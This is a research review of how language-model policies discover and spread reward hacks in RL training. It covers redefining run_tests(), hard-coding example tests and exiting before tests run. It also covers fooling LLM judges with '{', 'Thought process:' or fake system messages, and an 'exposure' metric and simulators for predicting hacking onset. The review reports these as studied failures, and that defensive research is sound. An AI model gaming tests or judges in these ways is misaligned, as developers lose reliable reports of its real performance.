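The temperatures in the table apply only to the evaluation. Khalifa and colleagues did not vary the rollout temperature during training, so we can't tell from the figures whether a higher or lower one would have made either model find its hack sooner.

At temperature 0 a finished policy always takes its most likely token, so its hacking rate is roughly the share of puzzles on which a hack is its most likely response. At temperature 1 the rate is the average probability of a hack. A policy that hacked every puzzle with a probability of 85% at temperature 1 would hack nearly all of them at temperature 0, and this is close to what the larger model does. Khalifa and colleagues describe this as a collapse onto one stereotyped response, which random sampling sometimes disturbs. The responses that aren't hacks may not be honest solutions, since the table doesn't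 separate honest solutions from failed ones.

The smaller model, by contrast, hacked at a rate of 60% at both temperatures. It probably hacks some puzzles almost always and others almost never, perhaps because it can solve those others. If it were about as likely to hack as not on every puzzle, its rate would change much more between the two temperatures.

Evaluating a policy at a single temperature can therefore misstate how often it hacks during training. The larger model hacked in 80–90% of its training rollouts, and its evaluated rate was 85.0% at temperature 1 but 96.3% at temperature 0.

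### Rare hacks that take over, and some that don't

Other models have gone from almost no hacking to frequent hacking without earlier examples of it. In one environment built on LeetCode programming problems, the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model defines its own run_tests(), that function replaces the real one. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. With 256 rollouts per step, that is about one attempt every four or five steps, or about 18 in the first 80 steps if the rate had stayed the same. In every run without a countermeasure, the model learned to hack in about 80 to 100 steps. For a LeetCode environment with a loophole, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports final hacking rates of 79.0% for Qwen3-4B and 75.2% for Qwen3-8B.

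That starting rate does not reliably predict how soon hacking will become common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on LeetCode problems with this kind of loophole. A policy that hacked more at the start could take longer than one that hacked less to reach the point where half its rollouts were hacks.

The research group EleutherAI had much more trouble getting Qwen3 models to hack. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier and a hint in the problem text. Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the measured gap between the flawed and the secure verifier grew about a fifth as fast as the reward, and much of that gap came from genuine but buggy solutions that passed weak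 tests.

Since Qwen3-8B hacked readily on LeetCode, the model can't be the whole explanation. On LeetCode a single exploit works on every problem, so each reward for it makes further rewards more likely. When there are 26 kinds of exploit, one that earns reward on one problem fails on most others, and each failure discourages its use. The policy has to read the hint and pick the right exploit, or learn a general habit of looking for one.

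EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models are slow to form such a habit, and tested this by fine-tuning models on examples of 13 exploit types and evaluating them on 13 others. When prompted to find exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen3-32B exploited fewer than 5%. The two models were equally able to hack but differed in their propensity to do it.

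Later work by EleutherAI looked at how the first exploits arise. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on exploits and sampled the model at intervals on exploit types it had not trained on. At the first checkpoint, two of about 10,000 attempts succeeded. Of the 56 exploits found at step 15, 62.5% had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning. In those cases, the model had been working on the problem normally and happened to write code that fooled the verifier. By step 44, only 16.7% of exploits lacked such words. EleutherAI used fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, but Qwen2.5-3B's altered target looks partly accidental in the same way.

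The rate of accidental hacks is also hard to estimate in advance. EleutherAI tried to measure very low exploit rates by starting the model's reasoning with text that made an exploit more likely, then correcting for how unlikely that text was. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low because most of the real exploits didn't begin with such reasoning.

### Knowledge of hacks without examples

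A model can also learn about hacks from text that describes them. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on synthetic documents about reward hacks, then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those hacks worked. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

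The researchers generated about 70,000 invented news articles, research papers, blog posts and other documents describing three hacks. One returns an object that counts as equal to anything, one ends the program with a success code before the tests run, and one adds a configuration file that interferes with the testing software. After training on these documents, models mentioned these hacks in 25–30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, up from 0–7% before.

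Before reinforcement learning, the models that knew about the hacks used them very rarely without hints in the prompt, and the original models never did. During reinforcement learning without hints, both Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, learned to hack in both of their runs, and GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B did not. All four learned to hack when the prompt also described the hacks, even though it said not to use them. The comparison runs had the loopholes closed, so they don't show whether the Olmo models would have found the hacks without the documents.

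GPT-OSS thus learned to hack readily from EleutherAI's examples but not from documents alone. This may be because an example trains the model directly to produce a hack when it sees a coding problem, while a document only provides the information. The experiments differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku on documents that portrayed Claude as a habitual reward hacker but contained no demonstrations. On simple coding tasks where the prompt revealed a flaw in the grader, the model tried to overwrite the test in 0.09% of responses, up from 0.02%, and succeeded in 0.03%. More realistic post-training brought the rate back to zero or close to it. Qwen3-4B learned to hack on LeetCode from the same starting rate of 0.09%, which an evaluator might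 well dismiss.

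## Which flaws of an AI judge a policy finds first

Rule-based checkers reject many correct answers because their form is unexpected, so developers often use a language model to judge whether the policy's answer matches a reference answer. These judges recognise more correct answers than rules do, but they also accept some answers that contain no solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. The policy had begun to answer with short openers such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding them. In a later test on general questions, the same judge accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time.

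A policy doesn't exploit every flaw its judge has. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on maths with two judges, the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and a version of it fine-tuned to judge more accurately. After about 450 steps, the policy learned to fool the fine-tuned judge with a lone "{" or long strings of gibberish. It never learned to fool the original judge, although in direct tests that judge accepted meaningless symbols 24% of the time and gibberish 21%. The researchers suspected that their policies were too weak to exploit these flaws.

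### Exposure

Tests of this kind measure what a judge accepts but not how often a policy would produce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate × rollouts per step

Exposure is the expected number of rewarded hacks per training step. It equals the number of rollouts per step, times the share of rollouts that give a particular wrong answer, times the false-positive rate, which is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that answer. Suppose a policy answers with "{" 4% of the time and the judge accepts it on 60% of problems. With 256 rollouts per step, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.6, or about 6.1. If the policy answers with "Thought process:" 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts it on 90% of problems, the exposure is about 0.7. "Thought process:" would look like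 the worse flaw in a test of the judge alone, but the policy would at first earn about nine times as many rewards for "{".

Lyu and colleagues predicted that a policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on maths problems with whole-number answers. They looked for 14 patterns of worthless answer, including lone symbols, random characters, false claims of a proof, and fake system messages telling the judge to say yes.

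The untrained policy hardly ever produced any of the 14, which together made up 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if a judge accepted every one, the exposure would be below 0.03, or about eight rewards in a run of 300 steps.

The researchers therefore taught the policy the patterns in a short fine-tuning stage. They took 2,000 of its own correct answers and replaced some with patterns, so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They prepared three starting policies and rotated the percentages between them, so every pattern had each percentage once. Without the rotation, a judge might happen to accept the patterns the policy produced most often, and it would be hard to separate the effect of how often the policy produced a pattern from the effect of whether the judge accepted it.

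They measured both factors before reinforcement learning began. To measure acceptance, they showed each judge every pattern on 471 problems. To measure propensity, they drew 4,000 responses from each starting policy on each set of problems. By the 3/n rule, a pattern that never appeared in 4,000 responses has a propensity of at most 0.075% and an exposure of at most 0.19.

The 36 main runs were made up as follows:

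- 24 runs used four judges, each with the three starting policies on both hard and easy problems.
- Nine runs used three further judges on hard problems only, to check whether the results carried over.
- Three control runs began from a policy whose fine-tuning data contained no patterns.

The judge supplied the only reward. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 held-out problems twice, and a rule-based checker that had no influence on training identified the wrong answers. For each pattern, Lyu and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers that both showed the pattern and fooled the judge. They counted the pattern as exploited when this share was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive tests, and they dated the onset to the first of those tests.

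### The pattern that took off first

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and the highest propensity in two, and in five runs it had neither.

A broader comparison covered every pattern in the 24 runs with the first four judges. An exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one in 97.4% of pairings, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate alone and 84.7% for propensity alone. The false-positive rate probably does well because it rules out the many patterns that a judge nearly always rejects. Exposure improves on it most when a judge readily accepts a pattern that the policy rarely produces. The result of 12 out of 12 is also weaker evidence than it appears, because those runs started from only three policies.

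Lyu and colleagues tested both judges from the earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. Policies trained from the same three starting points exploited the fine-tuned judge every time and the original judge once. Yet the fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%. The difference in how easily the judges are fooled could also explain why the 7-billion-parameter policy exploited only one of them, though nobody measured that policy's propensities.

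In the main runs, policies never learned to exploit a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. Lyu and colleagues used this cut-off to predict whether exploitation would occur with the three further judges, and were right in eight of nine runs. One of those judges was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model that accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems and almost nothing else. They correctly predicted no exploitation for the starting policy that had seen "{" at the lowest dose.

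### Two patterns at a time

Patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main experiment, far more than a developer would probably include by accident. Six further runs used only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. That is closer to the share of hacks in the Countdown-Code data, which was 1.2%.

The researchers chose each pair so that the pattern with the higher exposure would be lower on one of exposure's two factors. In four runs, the higher-exposure pattern had the lower false-positive rate (61% against 90%, or 69% against 86%) but 3.6 to 5.6 times the propensity. In the other two, the higher-exposure pattern had about three quarters of the other's propensity, but the judge accepted it three times as often. Before each run, the researchers recorded a predicted winner and a 90% window for its onset. In the table, "false authority" is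 a claim that an advanced method has confirmed the answer, and "false proof" is a claim that unnamed theorems prove it.

| Predicted winner (exposure) | Rival pattern (exposure) | Predicted onset (window) | First pattern exploited | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority (3.33) | False proof (1.35) | 82 (44–153) | False authority | 60 |
| False authority (3.37) | False proof (0.89) | 81 (43–151) | False authority | 50 |
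| "{" (4.33) | "Thought process:" (1.46) | 62 (33–117) | "{" | 40 |
| "{" (4.55) | "Thought process:" (1.24) | 59 (32–111) | "{" | 40 |
| False proof (3.23) | Fake system message (1.43) | 84 (45–158) | False proof | 60 |
| False proof (3.66) | Fake system message (1.55) | 74 (40–139) | False proof | 50 |

The predicted steps come from a curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the main runs, onset ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03. Doubling the exposure roughly halves the time to onset. For the two examples above, with exposures of 6.1 and 0.7, the curve gives onsets at about steps 43 and 410.

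Such a curve would follow if every pattern needed the same number of rewards before onset. The number was only roughly constant, since exploited patterns in the main runs had between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before onset. Early rewards also raise a pattern's propensity, so it soon collects more rewards per step than its starting exposure would predict. Propensity rose faster with two patterns than with 14, which is why all six onsets came earlier than predicted. Exposure therefore predicts which pattern is exploited first better than it predicts the exact time of onset.

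### Blocking one pattern, and later takeovers

A developer who finds a flaw might add a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the main runs with one pattern blocked by such a rule, again recording their predictions first. In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original run. In the other two they blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, and it began exploiting a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than it had begun exploiting the first.

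Exposure predicted the winner in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the other run, exposure favoured the fake system message, which the judge accepted on 30% of problems. But the judge already accepted 26% of the starting policy's responses overall, so the fake message did little better than an average response and never became common.

A policy can replace the first hack it finds with one the judge accepts more often. This happened by step 300 in three of the four runs that paired false authority with false proof or "{" with "Thought process:". In those three runs, the second pattern took off 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first. Its starting exposure was at most 1.46, but the judge accepted it more often. Once "{" fills most of a group, the group's average reward approaches the rate at which the judge accepts "{". "Thought process:" then earns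 a positive advantage on average because its acceptance rate is higher. The policy must keep sampling the second pattern for this to happen. In one of the false-authority runs, false proof had disappeared from the policy's outputs, and false authority stayed in place.

### Why exploitation needed hard problems

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight tries. No other main runs led to exploitation. This includes all 12 runs on easy problems, which the untrained policy had solved five to seven times in eight, although some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4.

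GRPO's advantages explain much of the difference, because a hack earns a smaller one when other rollouts in its group also pass. If the judge accepts a share q of a group's eight rollouts, and the standard deviation is the version that divides by seven, each accepted rollout gets an advantage of

A = √(7(1−q)/(8q))

At the start of training, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19–23% of responses to hard problems and 61–67% of responses to easy ones. The formula gives an accepted hack an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems, about 2.6 times the 0.7 to 0.8 it gives on easy ones. The judges were no easier to fool on hard problems, since they accepted 14.7% of the hacking responses in each set.

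Rejected hacks matter too, because they receive negative advantages. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f, the pattern's average advantage is proportional to

(f − q) / √(q(1−q))

If f is 60%, the average advantage is about +0.96 on hard problems with q at 21%. On easy problems with q at 64%, it is about −0.08, so training discourages the pattern however often the policy samples it. In a secondary analysis, Lyu and colleagues multiplied the average advantage by propensity. This score ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones in 99.3% of pairings, compared with 97.4% for exposure. It improved on exposure mainly by giving low scores to patterns on easy problems. But it didn't correct the failed prediction in the blocking test, where it ranked yet another pattern highest.

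Changing the algorithm would remove only part of the effect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to both very hard and very easy prompts. Dr. GRPO, a variant, leaves out this division, but an accepted hack would still have about 2.2 times the advantage on hard problems as on easy ones, because fewer other responses pass. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, and Lyu and colleagues did not train on both kinds from a single source.

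Harder tasks can also make a model more likely to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes tests without training in which five models played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty. Most models cheated more often as the games got harder.

Easy tasks don't protect against every kind of hack. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (Prime Intellect, 2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write short texts that met stated requirements, such as using no commas. A hidden part of the reward went to any text containing the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the responses after 38 training steps when the visible task was practically impossible and after 47 when it was trivial, but not until step 77 at one intermediate difficulty.

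The difference is probably due to how each hack is rewarded. With Lyu and colleagues' judges, a hack can at best earn the same reward as a correct answer, so it gains little where most answers are correct. "Silver" earned a bonus on top of the visible score. When every response gets full marks on the visible task, their rewards differ only by the bonus, so the bonus determines all the advantages.

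### Discovery without seeding

None of the three control runs led to exploitation, so Lyu and colleagues showed which pattern comes to dominate once a policy already produces several, but not how often a policy finds one unaided. With the first four judges, no pattern spread at the 0.3% dose, two of 112 did at 1.2%, and seven of 112 did at 4.0%. This effect of dose is less certain than it looks, because the planned trend test gave p = 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. All nine cases involved the same four patterns, so the design could not have given a p-value below 0.017. All the runs also trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the detectors could recognise only the 14 known patterns.

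Policies sometimes find such flaws unaided. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, includes a study in which a policy discovered a judge's mistakes and training collapsed in five of ten runs. Most of the wrong answers the judge accepted were empty. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes one accidental case among 16 runs. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained on factual questions showed nothing unusual for about 400 steps, then its score from the judge, GPT-4o, climbed from about 30% to 95%. It had learned to add headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. When Su had GPT-4o reformat other models' answers to the same questions without changing their content, the scores rose by 7 to 13 points. The style helped only some of the time, which may be why it took so long to spread.

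Prime Intellect measured how a hack's frequency before training affects how quickly a policy learns it. It rewarded one chosen word at a time in stories about an ancient forest. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.81% of stories before training and in half of them after 11 steps. "Midnight" started at 1.56% and took 18 steps to reach half, while "copper" started at 0.31% and took 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had almost reached half by step 100. The two lowest starting rates are rough, since they would correspond to just one and two stories out of 640.

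With a batch of 128 responses, "Tuesday" had an exposure of about 0.2, roughly a tenth of 1.92, the lowest exposure at which any pattern took off in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times higher, so each reward probably moved the policy much further. A developer would therefore need to calibrate a safety threshold for each training set-up rather than rely on 1.92.

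A policy can exploit some flaws without having to discover them, because its ordinary mistakes already trigger them. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school maths with judges that had no reference answer. From the start, these judges accepted 16–56% of the policies' ordinary wrong answers. The hack was a fluent solution with a mistake in it, which a 0.5-billion-parameter policy wrote in more than three quarters of its rollouts. With 64 rollouts per step, that works out to about 22 accepted wrong answers per step for the judge Qwen2.5-1.5B and about eight for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Hacking passed Wang's lower threshold after about 14 steps with the smaller judge and 49 with the larger. When a policy makes the exploitable mistake all the time, differences in how often that mistake is rewarded come mostly from the judge's false-positive rate.

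Lyu and colleagues sampled every rollout at temperature 1 without truncation, so their experiments don't test the effect of temperature. Temperature would probably act through propensity, since it changes how often the policy writes "{" but not whether the judge accepts it. If "{" were as likely at each temperature as hard-coding was in the earlier coding example, and the judge accepted it 60% of the time, its exposure would be 0.08 at T = 0.6, 1.5 at T = 1 and 6.0 at T = 1.5. A longer pattern, such as the fake system message, could become rarer at a high temperature, so the hack predicted to win might also change. More of the honest attempts would probably fail at a high temperature too, which would increase the advantage of any hack that passed.

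### Planted biases in CHERRL

Judges also score open-ended work, such as health advice, against a list of criteria called a rubric. A policy may then exploit a judge's preferences instead of its mistakes about correctness. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed that adds a known bias to the reward. One judge scores the response against the rubric, and a second adds 0.5 if the response contains a chosen feature, so researchers can track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

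They trained Qwen3-4B with four biases on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. The biases favoured certain words, a rigid three-part format, a polite or reassuring tone, and self-praise. Onset is the step at which the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the favoured feature had become common among top-scoring responses.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset | Odds ratio |
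|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | None | – |
| HealthBench | Format | None | – |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means it was equally common in both, and lower values mean it was more common in bad ones. Features with low odds ratios took longer to spread, though this pattern comes from only six runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training on the rubric reinforces features that accompany good responses and discourages those that accompany bad ones. If so, a policy's propensity to use a hack can change before the policy has received much reward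 from the hack itself, and exposure measured at the start would not reflect that change.

A larger bonus brought the onset forward by different amounts. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for certain words on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70, but moved the onset for format on VerInstruct only from step 316 to step 262. The format hack also spread unusually slowly after its onset. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the format in 66% of attempts and the other three in at least 95%.

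The policy never exploited the polite tone on VerInstruct or the rigid format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that both features were too rare on those tasks for the policy to find during training, and that it might have found them in much longer runs. They did not measure how often the starting policy produced either feature, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

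## More rollouts per prompt and the onset of hacking in coding tasks

Exposure is proportional to the number of rollouts per step, so drawing more rollouts should make hacking start sooner. Deng and colleagues varied the number of rollouts, among other settings, to see whether a developer can predict hacking onset before training. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts are hacks. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems in 325 runs and labelled every one of the more than 19 million rollouts.

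Each run had one of two loopholes. In the first, described earlier, the policy can define run_tests(), the function that evaluates its solution. In the second, the prompt shows a few example tests and asks for minimal code that passes them, and the verifier accepts a program that passes only those examples. A program earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing either the full tests or the flawed check, so a successful hack earns as much as an honest solution.

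The researchers counted a rigged run_tests() as a hack even when the solution was correct, but they counted a program that passed the examples as a hack only if it failed all the other tests. The steps at which the model began exploiting each loophole are therefore not directly comparable.

### What extra rollouts do

By default, each training step used 16 problems with 16 rollouts each. In runs with 32 or 64 rollouts per problem, hacking could take over earlier. Deng and colleagues show this in plots but don't quantify it. They attribute it to larger samples being more likely to contain a rare hack, which training can then reinforce. A hack with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in any given rollout appears in 6.2% of groups of 64 rollouts, compared with 1.6% of groups of 16.

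However, training code usually averages the update over all rollouts, so each hack counts for less in a larger group, and four times as many hacks need not have four times the effect. With this averaging, the expected update towards a rare hack is its propensity times its advantage, and only the advantage depends on the group size. The table gives the advantage of a lone hack, first when every other rollout fails and then when a quarter of the group solves the problem honestly.

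| Rollouts per problem | Expected hacks per step | Advantage, no honest solutions | Advantage, a quarter honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.26 | 3.87 | 1.48 |
| 32 | 0.51 | 5.57 | 1.60 |
| 64 | 1.02 | 7.94 | 1.66 |

Going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt doubles the expected push toward hacking on problems the policy can't solve, but raises it by only 12% on problems it solves a quarter of the time. Exposure weights every rewarded hack equally, so it may overstate the effect of extra rollouts. The optimiser also rescales updates, so these ratios are a rough guide at best.

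The number of problems per step stayed at 16, so the runs with 64 rollouts per problem also drew four times as many rollouts per step. If hacking began in half as many steps, it would still have begun after twice as many rollouts. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a developer with a fixed sampling budget should draw more rollouts per problem or cover more problems.

One run per setting would not be enough to measure the effect. Deng and colleagues trained the larger model ten times with each of eight combinations of settings, then repeatedly split each set of ten runs into two groups of five. With 32 rollouts per problem, the median onset of hacking differed between the two groups by 40% on average. With 64, it differed by 22%.

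### Simulating a run before training

The simulator in *SimHack* tracks a policy's behaviour and ignores the model's parameters. For each problem it stores the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct solution, a hack and anything else. It takes the starting values from samples of the untrained policy and then repeats three steps:

1. Take the next problems in the planned order and draw the planned number of rollouts from their probabilities.
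2. Work out each rollout's advantage, as GRPO does.
3. Update the probabilities for every problem, including problems that were not in the batch.

The third step relies on parameters fitted to real training runs. Let Δ be the amount by which training has so far shifted the log-odds of a behaviour on one problem. Apart from a smoothing term, the update is

Δ_new = Δ + η(m·Δ + c)

where η is the learning rate. The numbers m and c depend on the rollouts just drawn. The first strengthens or weakens shifts that have already happened, and the second adds new ones. A rewarded hack on one problem can in this way raise the simulated hacking rate on others, much as shared parameters do in a real model.

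Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same settings. They then used it to predict onset for the 4-billion-parameter model under the eight combinations of problem order, learning rate and number of rollouts. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean the simulator put all eight in the right order.

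Five real runs with the target settings predicted the other five less accurately than the simulator did, with an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. A median of five varied runs is noisy, while the simulator can average over 100 simulated runs. One combination, with a lower learning rate, gave zero error for both methods. That would happen if its runs never reached onset, because the researchers recorded the last step as the onset for such runs. Without that combination, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

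The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model. Estimating the starting probabilities takes additional compute. For the run_tests() loophole, Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 samples for each of 992 problems. That is about a million samples, roughly as many as 20 training runs of the larger model would draw at the default settings. A developer needs to do this only once per starting policy. Even with this many samples, by the 3/n rule, a problem with no hacks in 1,024 samples could still have a propensity of up to 0.3%. The simulator replaces such zeros with a small positive value, so its predictions for the rarest hacks depend partly on that choice.

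### The order of the problems

Developers often train on easy problems first. When Deng and colleagues sorted problems by how often the starting policy solved them, easiest first, hacking took over earlier than under many other orders. They suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, and that on hard problems few honest solutions compete with a hack. In the experiments on AI judges, policies learned to exploit the judge only on hard problems, which supports this explanation.

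The researchers also designed problem orders meant to delay hacking and used the simulator to choose four. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average under these four than under four simpler orders, which were random, easy first, hack-prone problems first and hack-prone problems last. Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onsets was 0.79. The chosen orders also improved honest performance before onset by a relative 4.7%. The delay is useful to a developer who plans to stop training before hacking takes over, but the loophole was still there, and a longer run could still end in hacking.

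The simulator can also estimate how strongly a hack on one problem encourages hacking on the rest. The three most influential problems in the example-test loophole all involved shortcuts or hard-coding. In one, the task was to count the ways to colour a grid, and the policy's program returned a stored answer for three grid sizes and 0 for all others. At the start of training, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate. A starting rate that combines these behaviours would therefore be a poor guide to which of them will spread.

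### Starting frequency and difficulty

A higher starting rate of hacking did not always bring an earlier onset in the runs of Deng and colleagues. Starting frequency had a much more regular effect in Prime Intellect's experiments with rewarded words, where each doubling of a word's frequency above about 1% saved three to five steps. The two results are compatible because Prime Intellect changed only the rewarded word and kept the model, prompt and training settings the same, so little besides frequency could affect the timing. Different starting policies can also differ in how often they solve the problems honestly and how readily a hack spreads from one problem to another.

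Prime Intellect's figures also suggest why rare hacks take so long. If the odds of a rewarded word grow by the same factor at every step, the result for "forgotten", the most frequent of the four words above, implies a factor of about 1.25. That factor also predicts the 18 steps that "midnight" took, but it predicts only 26 steps for "copper", which took 45, and 29 for "Tuesday", which needed more than 100.

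Prime Intellect attributes the extra time to an early search phase. With 128 responses per step, "copper" would at first appear about once every two or three steps, so waiting for its first appearance accounts for only a small part of the delay. Rewards for a rare word also remain infrequent after it first appears, and many steps include none. More rollouts per step would help most in this phase and would matter less for a word such as "forgotten", which already appears about ten times per step.

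"Ocean" started at 0.47% and took 44 steps, practically the same as "copper", though such low starting rates are only rough estimates.

Difficulty had a less regular effect. The rewarded word "silver" spread faster when the visible task was trivial or nearly impossible than at one difficulty in between. With the full list of requirements, it reached half of the responses after 58 steps when a text earned partial credit and after 38 when it had to meet every requirement at once. The hack spread most slowly when the policy could still steadily improve at the visible task. Adding a rule against the letter "v" made the hack spread faster, even though "silver" breaks that rule. So many other words contain the letter that the visible score soon stopped rising, which left the bonus for "silver" as the main way to increase the reward.

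Both sets of experiments support using coding problems that the policy sometimes solves rather than ones it can't solve. Very easy problems may be safer in the LeetCode runs than in the "silver" ones, because a LeetCode hack earns no bonus on top of the reward for a correct program.

### Training temperature and hacking

Deng and colleagues sampled every rollout at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. No published study seems to have trained language models at several rollout temperatures and measured how soon they find a rare loophole. The temperature studies described earlier measured task performance, and Khalifa and colleagues varied temperature only when evaluating finished models.

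The closest experiments reward a policy for its confidence in its own answers, or for agreeing with the majority of its rollouts, instead of using a verifier. The policy can then raise its reward by becoming more certain of wrong answers, which counts as reward hacking because its solutions don't improve.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems with four such confidence rewards. One favours next-token distributions far from uniform, another favours those with low entropy, a third favours responses with a high average log-probability, and the last favours a wide gap between the two most likely tokens. The table gives the highest and final LiveCodeBench accuracies, in percent, at two training temperatures.

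| Confidence reward | Highest, T = 0.8 | Highest, T = 1.2 | Final, T = 0.8 | Final, T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from uniform | 15.1 | 15.8 | 12.8 | 11.0 |
| Low token entropy | 15.9 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 11.7 |
| Average log-probability | 15.2 | 15.6 | 12.9 | 12.1 |
| Gap between top two tokens | 15.6 | 15.6 | 13.4 | 11.8 |

Accuracy rose and then fell in every run, and responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,300 or fewer. Final accuracy was lower at the higher temperature for all four rewards. The differences are only 0.8 to 1.8 points on a 279-problem test, so their consistent direction is stronger evidence than their size.

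*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that a higher temperature mostly delayed the decline when a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on maths using majority voting and four confidence rewards. With majority voting, training soon became unstable at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8, while 1.2 kept it stable for longer but lowered its best accuracy. A temperature of 1.2 also delayed collapse with three of the confidence rewards. With the fourth, which rewards distance from a uniform distribution, it kept entropy high and led to lower scores than a temperature of 1.0 did.

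These results don't necessarily contradict those of Jin and colleagues, because a run can collapse later and still end at a lower accuracy. The models and tasks also differed. Neither study shows how temperature affects the discovery of a rare hack, because both rewarded the policy for confidence. Every rollout has some level of confidence, so training can start raising it at the first step without the policy having to discover anything.

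The maths experiments also varied the number of rollouts. Majority voting collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per problem and within 220 with 16, but remained stable through a full pass over the data with eight or fewer. As in the LeetCode runs, failure came sooner with more rollouts, but for a different reason. The majority answer is common by definition, and a larger vote picks the same answer more consistently, whether it is right or wrong.

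Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) use the term reward hacking differently in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths with GRPO, always at a temperature of 1.0. Between steps 200 and 240, accuracy on the training rollouts fell only from 79.4% to 76.7%, but test accuracy fell from 73.6% to 58.4%. They call this larger drop in test accuracy a classic sign of reward hacking. Their method, ERPO, which penalises changes in the probabilities the model assigns to the training questions, kept test accuracy at 78.4%.

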